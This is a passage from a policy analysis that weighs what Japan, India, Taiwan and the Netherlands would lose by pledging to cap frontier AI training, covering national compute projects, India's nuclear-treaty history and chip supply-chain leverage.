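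Noetra's goal is "physical AI", meaning models that control robots, vehicles and factories. The Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026) argues for this focus on the grounds that AI competition is moving from training on ever more web data to using workplace data, of which Japanese manufacturers have a great deal. If that is right, a cap on training would hurt Japan less than its budget suggests.

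But the first step is an ordinary general-purpose model. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out the timetable:

- From fiscal 2026, a reasoning model that understands Japanese and follows instructions.
- By fiscal 2028, a model that handles text, images, video and audio together.
- By fiscal 2030, a model that understands physical space and can work in the real world.

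METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) sets a modest goal for the first model, which is to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. Crypto News Australia's *Japanese Giants Unite to Build the Brain Behind the World’s Machines* gives a target of a trillion parameters, but the training compute also depends on how many of them are active and how much data is used. With 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the middle cap. If every parameter were active, the same data would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the cap. The first design is more likely, since recent models of this size from Mistral and others activate only a fraction of their parameters.

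The headline figure of ¥1 trillion is also not guaranteed. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that only ¥387.3 billion is in the fiscal 2026 budget and that the rest depends on progress. NEDO, the state agency that manages the money, says in its basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, that outside experts will assess the models every year and decide whether the project should continue.

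IDC thinks the team has the necessary technical skill and sees the investors as the main risk. The project needs their factory data, which they regard as confidential, and each may want a model that suits its own products, so the result could be "optimal for no one".

### Japan's largest machines

Noetra will begin on computers owned by Japanese providers. One candidate is SoftBank's platform with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In July 2025 SoftBank (2025) called it the world's largest operating machine of a particular Nvidia design. That December, SoftBank launched a second platform, which serves outside customers and the development of Sarashina (SoftBank, 2025). The main public machine for AI is ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips.

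Noetra's own machine will be far larger, with 27,500 Rubin chips and 140 megawatts of capacity (NVIDIA, 2026). The site is in Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Construction should start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to middle cap | Time to frontier cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
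| ABCI 3.0 | 6,100 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 47 days | 13 years |
| SoftBank's first Blackwell platform | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 29 days | 8 years |
| Noetra, from June 2028 | 110,000 to 250,000 | 3.8 to 8.6 × 10^26 | 1 to 3 days | 4 to 9 months |

The range for Noetra counts each Rubin chip as four to nine H100s, as does the range for South Korea's frontier project. IDC's comparison supports this range, rating the machine at no less than 30 times ABCI 3.0, which would be about 184,000 H100-equivalents.

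A 100-day run on this machine would thus reach 38 to 86% of the frontier cap. The machine is better suited to such a run than most of those planned in France or South Korea, because it is mainly for one developer. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about fifteen times the frontier cap by June 2028. Noetra's best 100-day run would then be 3 to 6% the size of the largest runs.

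The state's maximum contribution of ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) may cover little more than the machine, so the investors may have to pay for much of the research. At the price South Korea has budgeted for chips of the same generation, the 27,500 chips would cost about $8 billion, but at the cost per megawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle site, the whole facility would cost $4.5 billion.

### A fallback that runs on American chips

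Japan was preparing to lose access to foreign models three months before the American order that shut off Anthropic's newest models. NEDO's March 2026 plan justifies public funding partly on the grounds that foreign trade controls could decide whether there is a market for a Japanese general-purpose model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the foreign customers affected by the order had no contractual remedy.

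Noetra would protect Japan against a repeat of that order. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* commits the company to releasing trained weights within Japan during the project, so Japanese companies would keep a working model even if the project later failed.

The project offers little protection against a cut in chip supplies. IDC calls the arrangement "a sovereignty built on dependence", because Nvidia supplies the chips and the design of the whole facility. CNAS likewise argues that national data centres in general move a country's dependence from American cloud services to American hardware. Preferred Networks already designs some AI chips, and Japan could eventually manufacture its own if Rapidus succeeds, but replacing Nvidia would still take years. Japan is stronger in chip materials and equipment, which a promise not to train models would not affect.

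METI wants a Japanese model so that companies can train on sensitive factory data without worry, but an open-weight model on a company's own servers would do that more cheaply. Noetra's added benefit is control over what the next model is good at. NEDO gives the example of electricity use, since Japan imports most of its energy and its developers need efficient models more than American or Chinese developers do. A pledge would take away part of that control, though developers could still work on efficiency below the cap.

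### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

SoftBank is helping to build the fallback, while its parent company, SoftBank Group, is one of the main investors in American frontier AI. By the end of 2025, SoftBank Group had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI and owned about 11% of the company. That investment is about five times the maximum the Japanese government may spend on Noetra, and would cover the chips and buildings for two training runs at the frontier cap. SoftBank Group is also a founding partner of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States.

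If Japan alone renounced frontier AI, SoftBank Group's stake in OpenAI would be safe, just as Gulf investments in American developers would be. SoftBank could even move money from Japanese projects to OpenAI. Japan's largest AI investor would then fund and profit from work abroad that Japan had renounced at home. But Japan would not gain secure access to frontier AI, because a shareholder with 11% cannot overrule an American export order.

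Japan could close this gap by also banning its companies from financing training above the cap. Forcing SoftBank Group to sell its existing shares would achieve almost nothing, because OpenAI has already received the money and another investor would then own the shares. A ban on new investment would have more effect, but OpenAI could probably replace that money, as it could Gulf money.

The Japanese state also has money at stake. Under its tariff agreement with Washington, Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States, in fields that include energy, chips and AI. METI's *経済産業省関係 令和８年度当初予算案の概要* (2025) provides ¥1.78 trillion in government bonds to strengthen the state insurer that backs these investments. The government would pay out on the bonds only if the insurer faced very large claims, and much of the investment is unrelated to AI. Still, a pledge with a strict financing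 clause could conflict with the tariff agreement, and that would probably hurt Japan more than losing Noetra.

SoftBank Group's stake in OpenAI would be in danger if the United States signed as well, because OpenAI's value depends heavily on the expectation of better models, and a cap would end or delay them. That loss would come from the American pledge, so it does not count towards the cost of Japan's own. But it gives SoftBank a strong reason to lobby the Japanese government against a joint agreement, even one that did not affect Noetra.

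### What Japan would lose at home

Japan would lose the least by making a pledge before April 2027, when construction at Sakai is due to begin, because the government could still cancel or shrink the machine with little waste. If Japan made the pledge later, Noetra could still use the chips to run models for robots and generate training data for small models, but it would have far more chips than it needed.

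The low cap would defeat the project's first aim, because Noetra could not train a general-purpose model as strong as today's best open ones unless methods improved. An exemption for specialised AI, like the one in the MIRI draft, might allow some of the later work on robots, but probably not the general model it would build on. At the middle cap, Noetra could build something close to Mistral Large 4 and then train smaller models for factories. It would have to give up larger successors, and it would be hard to justify a machine that could reach the training limit in one to three days.

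Noetra's CEO, Tamba, told Reuters that the robot AI startup is a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). Tamba has an interest in saying so, but 44 of the country's best-known organisations back the project, so any government would find it awkward to abandon.

If Japan renounced frontier AI, few people outside the country would notice. No leading developer relies on Japanese models, and Nvidia could easily sell Noetra's chips to someone else. The pledge would become valuable if the United States and China had both stopped frontier training. SoftBank Group could then no longer pay for it in America and might look elsewhere. Japan would have experienced teams, a large machine and an investor used to spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, and the pledge would keep this money and these people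 from coming together.

### Verdict

Japan passes the cost test at the low cap, since it has already trained at least two models above that size and is paying for more. It passes less clearly at the middle cap, because Noetra has funding for a machine that makes sense only for larger models but has not committed to a run above that cap. Japan fails at the frontier cap for now, and the Sakai machine is the project most likely to change that. If it opens on time in June 2028 and the state keeps paying, Japan could be giving up a frontier-cap run it could have completed within nine months.

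Japan fails the effect test at all three caps while the United States and China continue. A pledge that leaves SoftBank Group free to invest abroad would not reduce Japan's own contribution to frontier AI. If the United States and China both stop, Japan passes at the low and middle caps immediately, and at the frontier cap once the Sakai machine is running.

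## India

India's best-documented AI models are smaller than those of South Korea or Japan. Judged by its chips and models alone, India would lose little by pledging to renounce frontier AI. But in 1968 it refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it had no nuclear weapons, because the treaty let five other states keep theirs. Indian ministers now talk about AI in similar terms.

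### The shared chips

The government's main AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an estimate that more than 40% of this goes to computing subsidies. The state pays part of the rent for approved users of chips owned by private companies. More than 38,000 chips are available through the programme, at a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour.

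The first round of bidding brought in 18,693 chips, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). If the average chip in the pool is about as fast as an H100, the pool could reach the middle cap in eight days and the frontier cap in a little over two years. But the chips belong to about fifteen companies at different sites, so nobody could use them all for one training run.

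Much of the pool seems to be idle. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives 9.3 million approved chip-hours for 237 projects, which the full pool could supply in ten days. The figure may leave out larger reservations for the 20 national models that the Mission supports. Still, a senior official told Business Standard in October that Indian demand was too low, and the government now wants the owners to sell computing time to customers worldwide.

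Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian companies were waiting three to six months for chips. Both reports can be true, because these companies want their own hardware, whereas the pool rents time to approved applicants and includes less popular AMD and Intel chips.

### Sarvam's two models

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, has trained the best-known Indian models on the Mission's chips. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives 16 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with about 2.4 billion and 10 billion active parameters. The rule of thumb gives:

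Sarvam 30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Sarvam 105B: 6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Both models are below the low cap. The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, but it would have had to add almost 40% to the larger model's total to put it over the cap. Sarvam had enough hardware for a much bigger run. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes training across more than 4,096 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that hardware could reach the low cap in a week and the middle cap in 71 days.

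In Sarvam's own tests, its 105B model matches foreign models of its size. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives it a lower relative standing, with 18 on its general index against 23 for the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On a hard test of command-line tasks, Sarvam 105B solved 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. Sarvam 105B does better in Indian languages, winning about 90% of comparisons on a benchmark that Sarvam designed, with Google's Gemini 3 as the judge.

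Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam promised in July to produce a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months, trained from scratch and meant to compete in coding, cybersecurity and science. If about 5% of the parameters are active, as in Mistral Large 4, and Sarvam uses as much data as before, training will take around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is four times the low cap and less than half the middle cap.

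Sarvam has the means to do this. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) puts its total funding at $349 million and its hardware at about 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, with a target of 10,000. The central government also has an interest in Sarvam, since it is due to receive 1 to 2% of the company in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

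### Announcements in Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which showcased Sarvam's models and Param2, a model from a university-led consortium. CNAS counts 11 government-backed AI projects in India, more than in any other country, including four computing programmes added in the first half of the year.

The private announcements were far larger. Reliance, the conglomerate that owns the Jio telecoms network, promised $110 billion over seven years. It is building a multi-gigawatt data centre campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat and planned to open the first 120 megawatts in the second half of 2026. Its rival Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. OpenAI agreed to take 100 megawatts from Tata's new data centre business and may expand this to 1 gigawatt. Google had already announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, as part of a $15 billion investment.

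| Chips or site | H100-equivalents | Time to middle cap | Time to frontier cap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's Blackwell chips | 5,000 | 58 days | 16 years | Available |
| Sarvam's target | 25,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Target |
| IndiaAI pool | about 38,000 | 8 days | 2.1 years | Spread over many sites |
| OpenAI and Tata, first 100 MW | 62,500 | 5 days | 15 months | Planned |
| Google at Visakhapatnam, 1 GW | 625,000 | 11 hours | 46 days | Planned |

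Estimates for the two planned sites are scaled from the power and chips at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. At that campus's cost per gigawatt, Google's $15 billion would pay for just under half a gigawatt, so the full site needs more money or cheaper chips.

Excluding unbuilt sites, TRG Datacenters' total for India falls to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.3% of the world's total in mid-2026. India also has far less AI investment than the US, according to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026).

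### Using AI widely

India's strategy depends more on how many people use AI than on the size of its models. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users there in May 2026, according to figures that Dhruvaraj cites, and Gemini had 229 million. Sarvam's models provide voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. The company also runs other developers' open-weight models on Indian servers, and it charges far less than American companies.

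Hemant Mohapatra of the venture capital firm Lightspeed told 凤凰网, in *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), that India needs services at lower prices and on a large scale. Sahdev would move public money from chips to data, because computing gets cheaper without subsidies, while nobody else will collect text and speech in India's many languages.

All three caps allow nearly all of this. Under the low cap, Sarvam could keep both of its released models but would have to abandon the trillion-parameter one, which it expects to finish by the end of January 2027. Under the middle cap, it could probably release that model, though not a much larger successor. The frontier cap would not stop anything Indian developers are preparing. It could affect Google's plans for Visakhapatnam if the pledge covered foreign tenants, but Google could use the site for inference instead, and would have good reason to,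 given the hundreds of millions of users in India.

India would find the terms of the MIRI draft harder to accept than its limit. Sarvam 105B is large enough to need the inspectors' approval, so an Indian company would need China's permission to train a model for Indian languages, including one used in the national identity system. Few Indian governments could agree to that, even for a small model.

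### India's case against the nuclear treaty

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified, and no other state can unless the definition is amended, which would require the consent of all five. A member may leave the treaty with three months' notice, but it cannot switch between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon status.

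In 1965 India supported a United Nations resolution calling for a balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and those without. The finished Non-Proliferation Treaty instead required inspections of the states without nuclear weapons but set no date for the others to disarm. V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva, said in May 1967 that countries without the bomb could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not "an atomic apartheid" in their economic development. He was objecting mainly to limits on peaceful nuclear technology.

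Later governments kept to this position. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2010, with states like India promising in return not to build any. Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, defended India's 1998 tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In 2007 Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee called the NPT a flawed treaty because it did not treat all states alike.

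India had security motives as well as the principle. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964, and India had failed to get security guarantees from the other nuclear powers. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would have found the language of equality useful.

Two other treaties help separate the motives. India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for everyone, and by 2009 it had destroyed its declared stockpile. That supports the argument from equality, although chemical weapons mattered far less to India's security than nuclear ones. In 1996 India rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all members from carrying out nuclear test explosions. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, called it an "unequal treaty" because the nuclear powers could keep their weapons and improve them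 in laboratories. Identical rules were therefore not enough for India when other countries started from a stronger position.

### Two rounds of tests and an exemption

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such exports. India continued with its own reactor designs and its limited supply of uranium.

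India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan tested its own within weeks, and the United States and Japan imposed sanctions. Washington lifted most of its sanctions within about three years. By 2005 it wanted India as a partner, partly because of China's rise, and offered to reopen civil nuclear trade.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved an exemption for India in September 2008. India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to international inspectors and repeated its voluntary promise not to test. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. India could then buy uranium and reactors from abroad, which is normally reserved for members of the treaty, who have either renounced the bomb or are among the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes.

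An Indian official could fairly conclude that refusing to join the treaty worked. But India waited 34 years after its first test for the exemption, and by 2008 a uranium shortage had cut its reactors' output to roughly half their capacity. The exemption also owed a great deal to India's size and American strategy. Pakistan has never received one, and many states with the technical ability to build a bomb chose to join the treaty instead.

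For a renunciation pledge, the most useful evidence is that India rejected the NPT six years before its first nuclear test, when it had no demonstrated capability to renounce. Joining the treaty would have removed its option to build nuclear weapons and placed it permanently in the lower class of states. A count of its weapons would have shown neither effect.

### Whether the argument carries over to AI

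Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", according to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026) shows that this right includes developing national models. A few days earlier, while other leaders were calling for oversight of frontier AI, he warned that AI must not create new divides, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026).

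India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said in July that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI (Prokerala, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). A cap signed now would come before those gaps close. The declaration of the 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi likewise calls for democratic access to AI resources, according to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026).

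None of these statements rejects a training cap. Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026) reports that Jaishankar has also called for regulation and guardrails, and has said that AI is hard to compare with nuclear technology because it has so many uses and affects so many people. That difference from nuclear technology makes the Indian objection stronger. Trivedi could accept, at least for argument's sake, that a few states had the bomb, but would not accept a limit on economic development. Large AI models are mainly an economic technology, so a pledge to stop making them would be the kind of limit Trivedi refused.

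An agreement that let the United States and China continue while India abstained would repeat almost everything India disliked about the NPT. India would very probably refuse it, even at the frontier cap, where the pledge would not stop any Indian project.

The MIRI draft is fairer because it binds both leading countries, but its cap, like the test ban of 1996, would preserve the leaders' advantage. American companies could keep running models far stronger than anything India has trained, and the ban on research would prevent India from catching up through better methods. The United States and China would also control the Executive Council. India could more easily accept the If Anyone Builds It version, whose council is mostly elected. Guaranteed access to the weights of strong existing models would also make a treaty easier for India to accept, because it would narrow the gap between India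 and the leaders.

India would find it much harder to hold out this time. It could run reactors of its own design for decades, but its AI developers depend on American chips, which Sahdev describes as outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. The government launched a $13.4 billion chip fund in August and hopes to be self-sufficient in about six years. That timeline is very optimistic for the most advanced chips, which even China struggles to make in quantity. Under the MIRI draft, a state that stayed out would lose its chip supply by default.

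Suppliers could exempt India's power reactors because inspectors could keep them separate from its weapons. India might expect another exemption because its market is large, but exempting frontier training would permit what the agreement was meant to stop, so India is more likely to bargain for better terms than to stay outside for decades. In December Jaishankar said that India needs both national capabilities and trusted partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). A long refusal would put those partnerships at risk.

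### The value of India's abstention, now and later

Frontier AI would advance just as quickly if India stopped training large models today, and the same is true of South Korea and Japan. India's many users give it some influence over American companies, but a promise not to train models would not change that influence.

India's engineers do not yet give it frontier AI capacity. Many of the best engineers work for American companies, where an Indian pledge would not apply to them, and few of those in India have worked on a very large training run. Sarvam has opened an office in San Francisco and hired an adviser who used to work at Mistral, which suggests that it still looks abroad for this experience.

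India's renunciation would matter far more if the United States and China had both stopped. Indian researchers who lost their work in California could return to a country with a large technology industry and, by then, perhaps a gigawatt data center. Two months would be more than enough for a training run at the frontier cap on a site like the one Google plans, though India would first have to take control of American-owned chips. The IndiaAI pool already poses a smaller danger, because if India stayed outside an agreement, the pool's owners could rent chips to developers from countries where large training runs were banned.

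India's signature would also influence other governments. India presents itself as a voice for developing countries, and if it publicly refused on grounds of equality, others could use the same argument to stay out. Most of them cannot train a frontier model, but some could host chips for a developer that can. This is a reason to seek India's agreement early, before the large sites open and it can demand more in return.

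### Verdict

India passes the cost test at the low cap, because Sarvam would have to abandon a model it is already building. It narrowly passes at the middle cap, since Sarvam has enough chips for a run that large but has not announced one. It fails at the frontier cap for now, and would pass in a few years only if the pledge covered foreign tenants or an Indian developer got control of a gigawatt site. The cost test does not measure standing, so India could refuse to sign even if it fails the test.

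India fails the effect test at all three caps as long as the United States and China continue. If both stop, India passes immediately at the low and middle caps, and at the frontier cap once one of the gigawatt sites is running.

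## Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers of chips

Even the United States relies on foreign companies for its AI chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no developer near the frontier, but frontier training depends on chips from Taiwanese factories, and those factories depend on Dutch machines. Each could make two kinds of pledge. A renunciation pledge would stop it from training large models itself, while a supply pledge would stop its companies from selling chips, or the means to make them, to anyone who trains above an agreed limit.

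### The supply chain, from lithography to memory

A chip factory coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects part of the circuit onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern and add new material. The factory repeats these steps dozens of times. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

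China's experience shows how hard ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are to replace. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for a working chip, about eleven years after the Dutch block began.

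Japan supplies many of the materials used to make chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO as major makers of wafers, and JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu as important makers of photoresist. Japanese companies have about half the world market for wafers and around 90% of the market for photoresist, according to common industry estimates. Tokyo Electron, another Japanese company, makes nearly all the machines that apply photoresist for EUV lithography.

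A factory that changes its photoresist has to retest its process, which can have more than a thousand steps. But when Japan tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chip materials going to South Korea in 2019, Korean factories kept running. They used their stocks, shipments that Japan still approved and photoresist from a Belgian plant, while Korean suppliers expanded.

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, whoever designs them. Published market shares vary with what they count. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) gives TSMC more than 60% of all contract chipmaking in 2024 and 90% of advanced chips. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government book, puts Taiwan's share of contract chipmaking at over 78%. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips, probably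 because it also counts companies like Intel that make their own. The higher figures are a better guide to AI chips. According to the consultancy Chmura, 94% of American imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan as of January 2026.

TSMC also controls nearly all the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. It is building factories in Arizona, but only one of the six planned was operating in early 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The American chip industry association expects the United States to have almost 30% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The country is further behind in packaging and testing, with a share of under 3%, according to *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) by ITIF, an American technology think tank.

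The last main component is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. SK Hynix had about 54 to 57% of the market between late 2025 and mid-2026, and Samsung and the American company Micron had around 20% each. These shares are approximate because they come from Penchan, an unsigned compilation of industry estimates. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, together have about three-quarters of the market. All three suppliers are effectively sold out.

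The times below are rough estimates and assume that only one country refuses while the others keep cooperating.

| Country and product | Market share | When chip output would fall | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, EUV machines | 100% | After a year or two, as new factories go without | About ten years |
| Japan, wafers and photoresist | About 50% and 90% | Within months, once stocks run out | A few years |
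| Taiwan, AI chips and packaging | Nearly all | Within months | Five years or more |
| South Korea, high-bandwidth memory | About 75% | Within months | Two to three years |

### What each pledge would cost

A renunciation pledge would hardly affect Taiwan and the Netherlands. Both have public projects to build models in their own languages, but neither has a known training run above the low cap. ASML and TSMC would keep all their customers, so American and Chinese developers would get the same chips as before.

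A supply pledge would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. High-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If memory made up a little over half of the 2024 total, or $12 billion, it cost about $32 billion in 2025, leaving $20 billion that went mostly to TSMC.

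| Company | Sales for the four designers' AI chips, 2025 | Total revenue, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Up to $20 billion | About $122 billion | About 16% |
| SK Hynix | About $18 billion | About $68 billion | About 26% |

The companies could make up some of this loss. AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic capacity in 2025, so TSMC could offer the freed capacity to makers of phones and computers. SK Hynix could switch some production to ordinary memory, which is also scarce. The packaging lines would be harder to reuse because they are used almost entirely for AI. The sales at stake are growing fast, so the loss in 2026 or 2027 would be much larger than these figures.

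Taiwan has more at stake than TSMC's sales because it also assembles servers. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States imported about $19 billion of servers and chips from Taiwan in April 2026, with roughly half of the value coming from American design and intellectual property. At that rate, the other half is worth more than $100 billion a year, or around a tenth of Taiwan's economy, though some of it pays for Korean memory.

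A supplier with competitors risks losing its customers for good if it stops selling to them. ITIF (2025) modelled a complete break between American chipmakers and the Chinese market. In the model, the American companies lost $77 billion of sales in the first year, while Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese competitors gained. If SK Hynix alone refused to supply AI chips, Samsung and Micron would take over its customers as fast as they could expand.

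ASML has no such competitor, but it can't easily stop supplying only AI chip production, because the machines that print AI chips also print phone processors. It would have to make its customers promise not to produce chips for frontier training, or stop selling them EUV machines and lose a large part of its business.

### The delay argument

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) models what governments would do if no international agreement stopped dangerous AI development. Its central assumption is that AI will automate the main bottlenecks in AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it could overpower everyone else. The superpowers would therefore race, and most middle powers could neither compete nor stop them.

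The paper treats Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as partial exceptions because they could withhold what AI research needs. But it predicts that the superpowers will build domestic supply chains "in a handful of years", so refusal would slow the race without ending it.

The first half of this argument is convincing. Chip factories have little spare capacity, and CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck is the company's wafer supply, not electricity. A refusal by TSMC would reduce the supply of new AI chips almost at once.

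Developers could keep training frontier models on existing chips for a while after deliveries stopped. Epoch AI found that developers typically publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. If deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, the United States would have about 43 million H100-equivalents, assuming it still had 72% of the world total. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2028 would need about 7 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, a sixth of the American stock. A year later, the largest run would need 36 million, leaving only about 7 million for customers and experiments.

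Developers could therefore keep up the trend for about two years by concentrating their chips, but would reach the limit of that approach in the third. If American factories filled the gap in 2032, training runs would stop growing for two or three years. Progress would continue more slowly, since better methods would still multiply effective training compute about threefold a year, compared with fifteenfold when runs grow too.

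Fully replacing these suppliers would probably take longer than "a handful of years". The American expansion planned for 2032 relies on TSMC's Arizona factories and ASML's machines, so a joint refusal by Taiwan and the Netherlands would set it back. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes self-sufficiency in chips as unrealistic for the United States. China has been under broad American controls on advanced chips for four years, and Huawei will still produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports a more favourable assessment of China's progress. That assessment is compatible with Huawei's low output if China has replaced many foreign parts without matching the most advanced ones.

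Smuggling has also helped China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. That would be roughly 950,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of computing capacity to power at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Smugglers could get these chips because Nvidia was selling millions elsewhere. If TSMC stopped making AI chips for everyone, there would be few new ones to divert.

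### Which superpower would suffer more

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a study by Daniel Carey of how chip shortages would spread through the American and Chinese economies. Carey used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace a shortage from the chip factory to the phones and cars that need the chips. The study modelled a shock to Taiwan's production and a break in trade between rival blocs, and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States.

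Other estimates also show China losing more than the United States. Bloomberg Economics expects a war over Taiwan to cost China 11% of GDP in the first year and the United States 6.6%. A 2022 study for the American chip industry put the losses from a blockade at 16% for China and 11% for the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed by Finviz.

This supports the view that suppliers have leverage over both superpowers, but it doesn't measure how long frontier AI would be delayed. For AI chips alone, though, the United States is probably more exposed than China. American developers get nearly all their chips from TSMC, whereas Huawei has a separate, much weaker supply chain that American controls have already cut off from TSMC. A refusal limited to AI chips would therefore slow the leading American developers most and narrow their lead over China. To put equal pressure on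 China, the suppliers would have to withhold ordinary chips as well, which would hurt them far more.

The suppliers would also suffer badly in a wider crisis. In Bloomberg's war scenario, South Korea loses 23% of GDP and Japan 14.7%, both more than China. Those figures include the effects of fighting and closed shipping routes, so a peaceful refusal would cost less.

### Dependence on Washington

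*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats the suppliers' leverage as depending mainly on how soon the superpowers could replace them. Washington could also force them to keep supplying, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and TSMC uses American design software and factory equipment. The United States has used this kind of dependence before. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American rules effectively closed that market.

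Washington can also put tariffs on the suppliers' chips. It has charged a 25% tariff on a narrow category of advanced chips since January 2026, according to ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026). But a tariff is a weak response to a refusal, because it raises the price of chips that American companies badly want.

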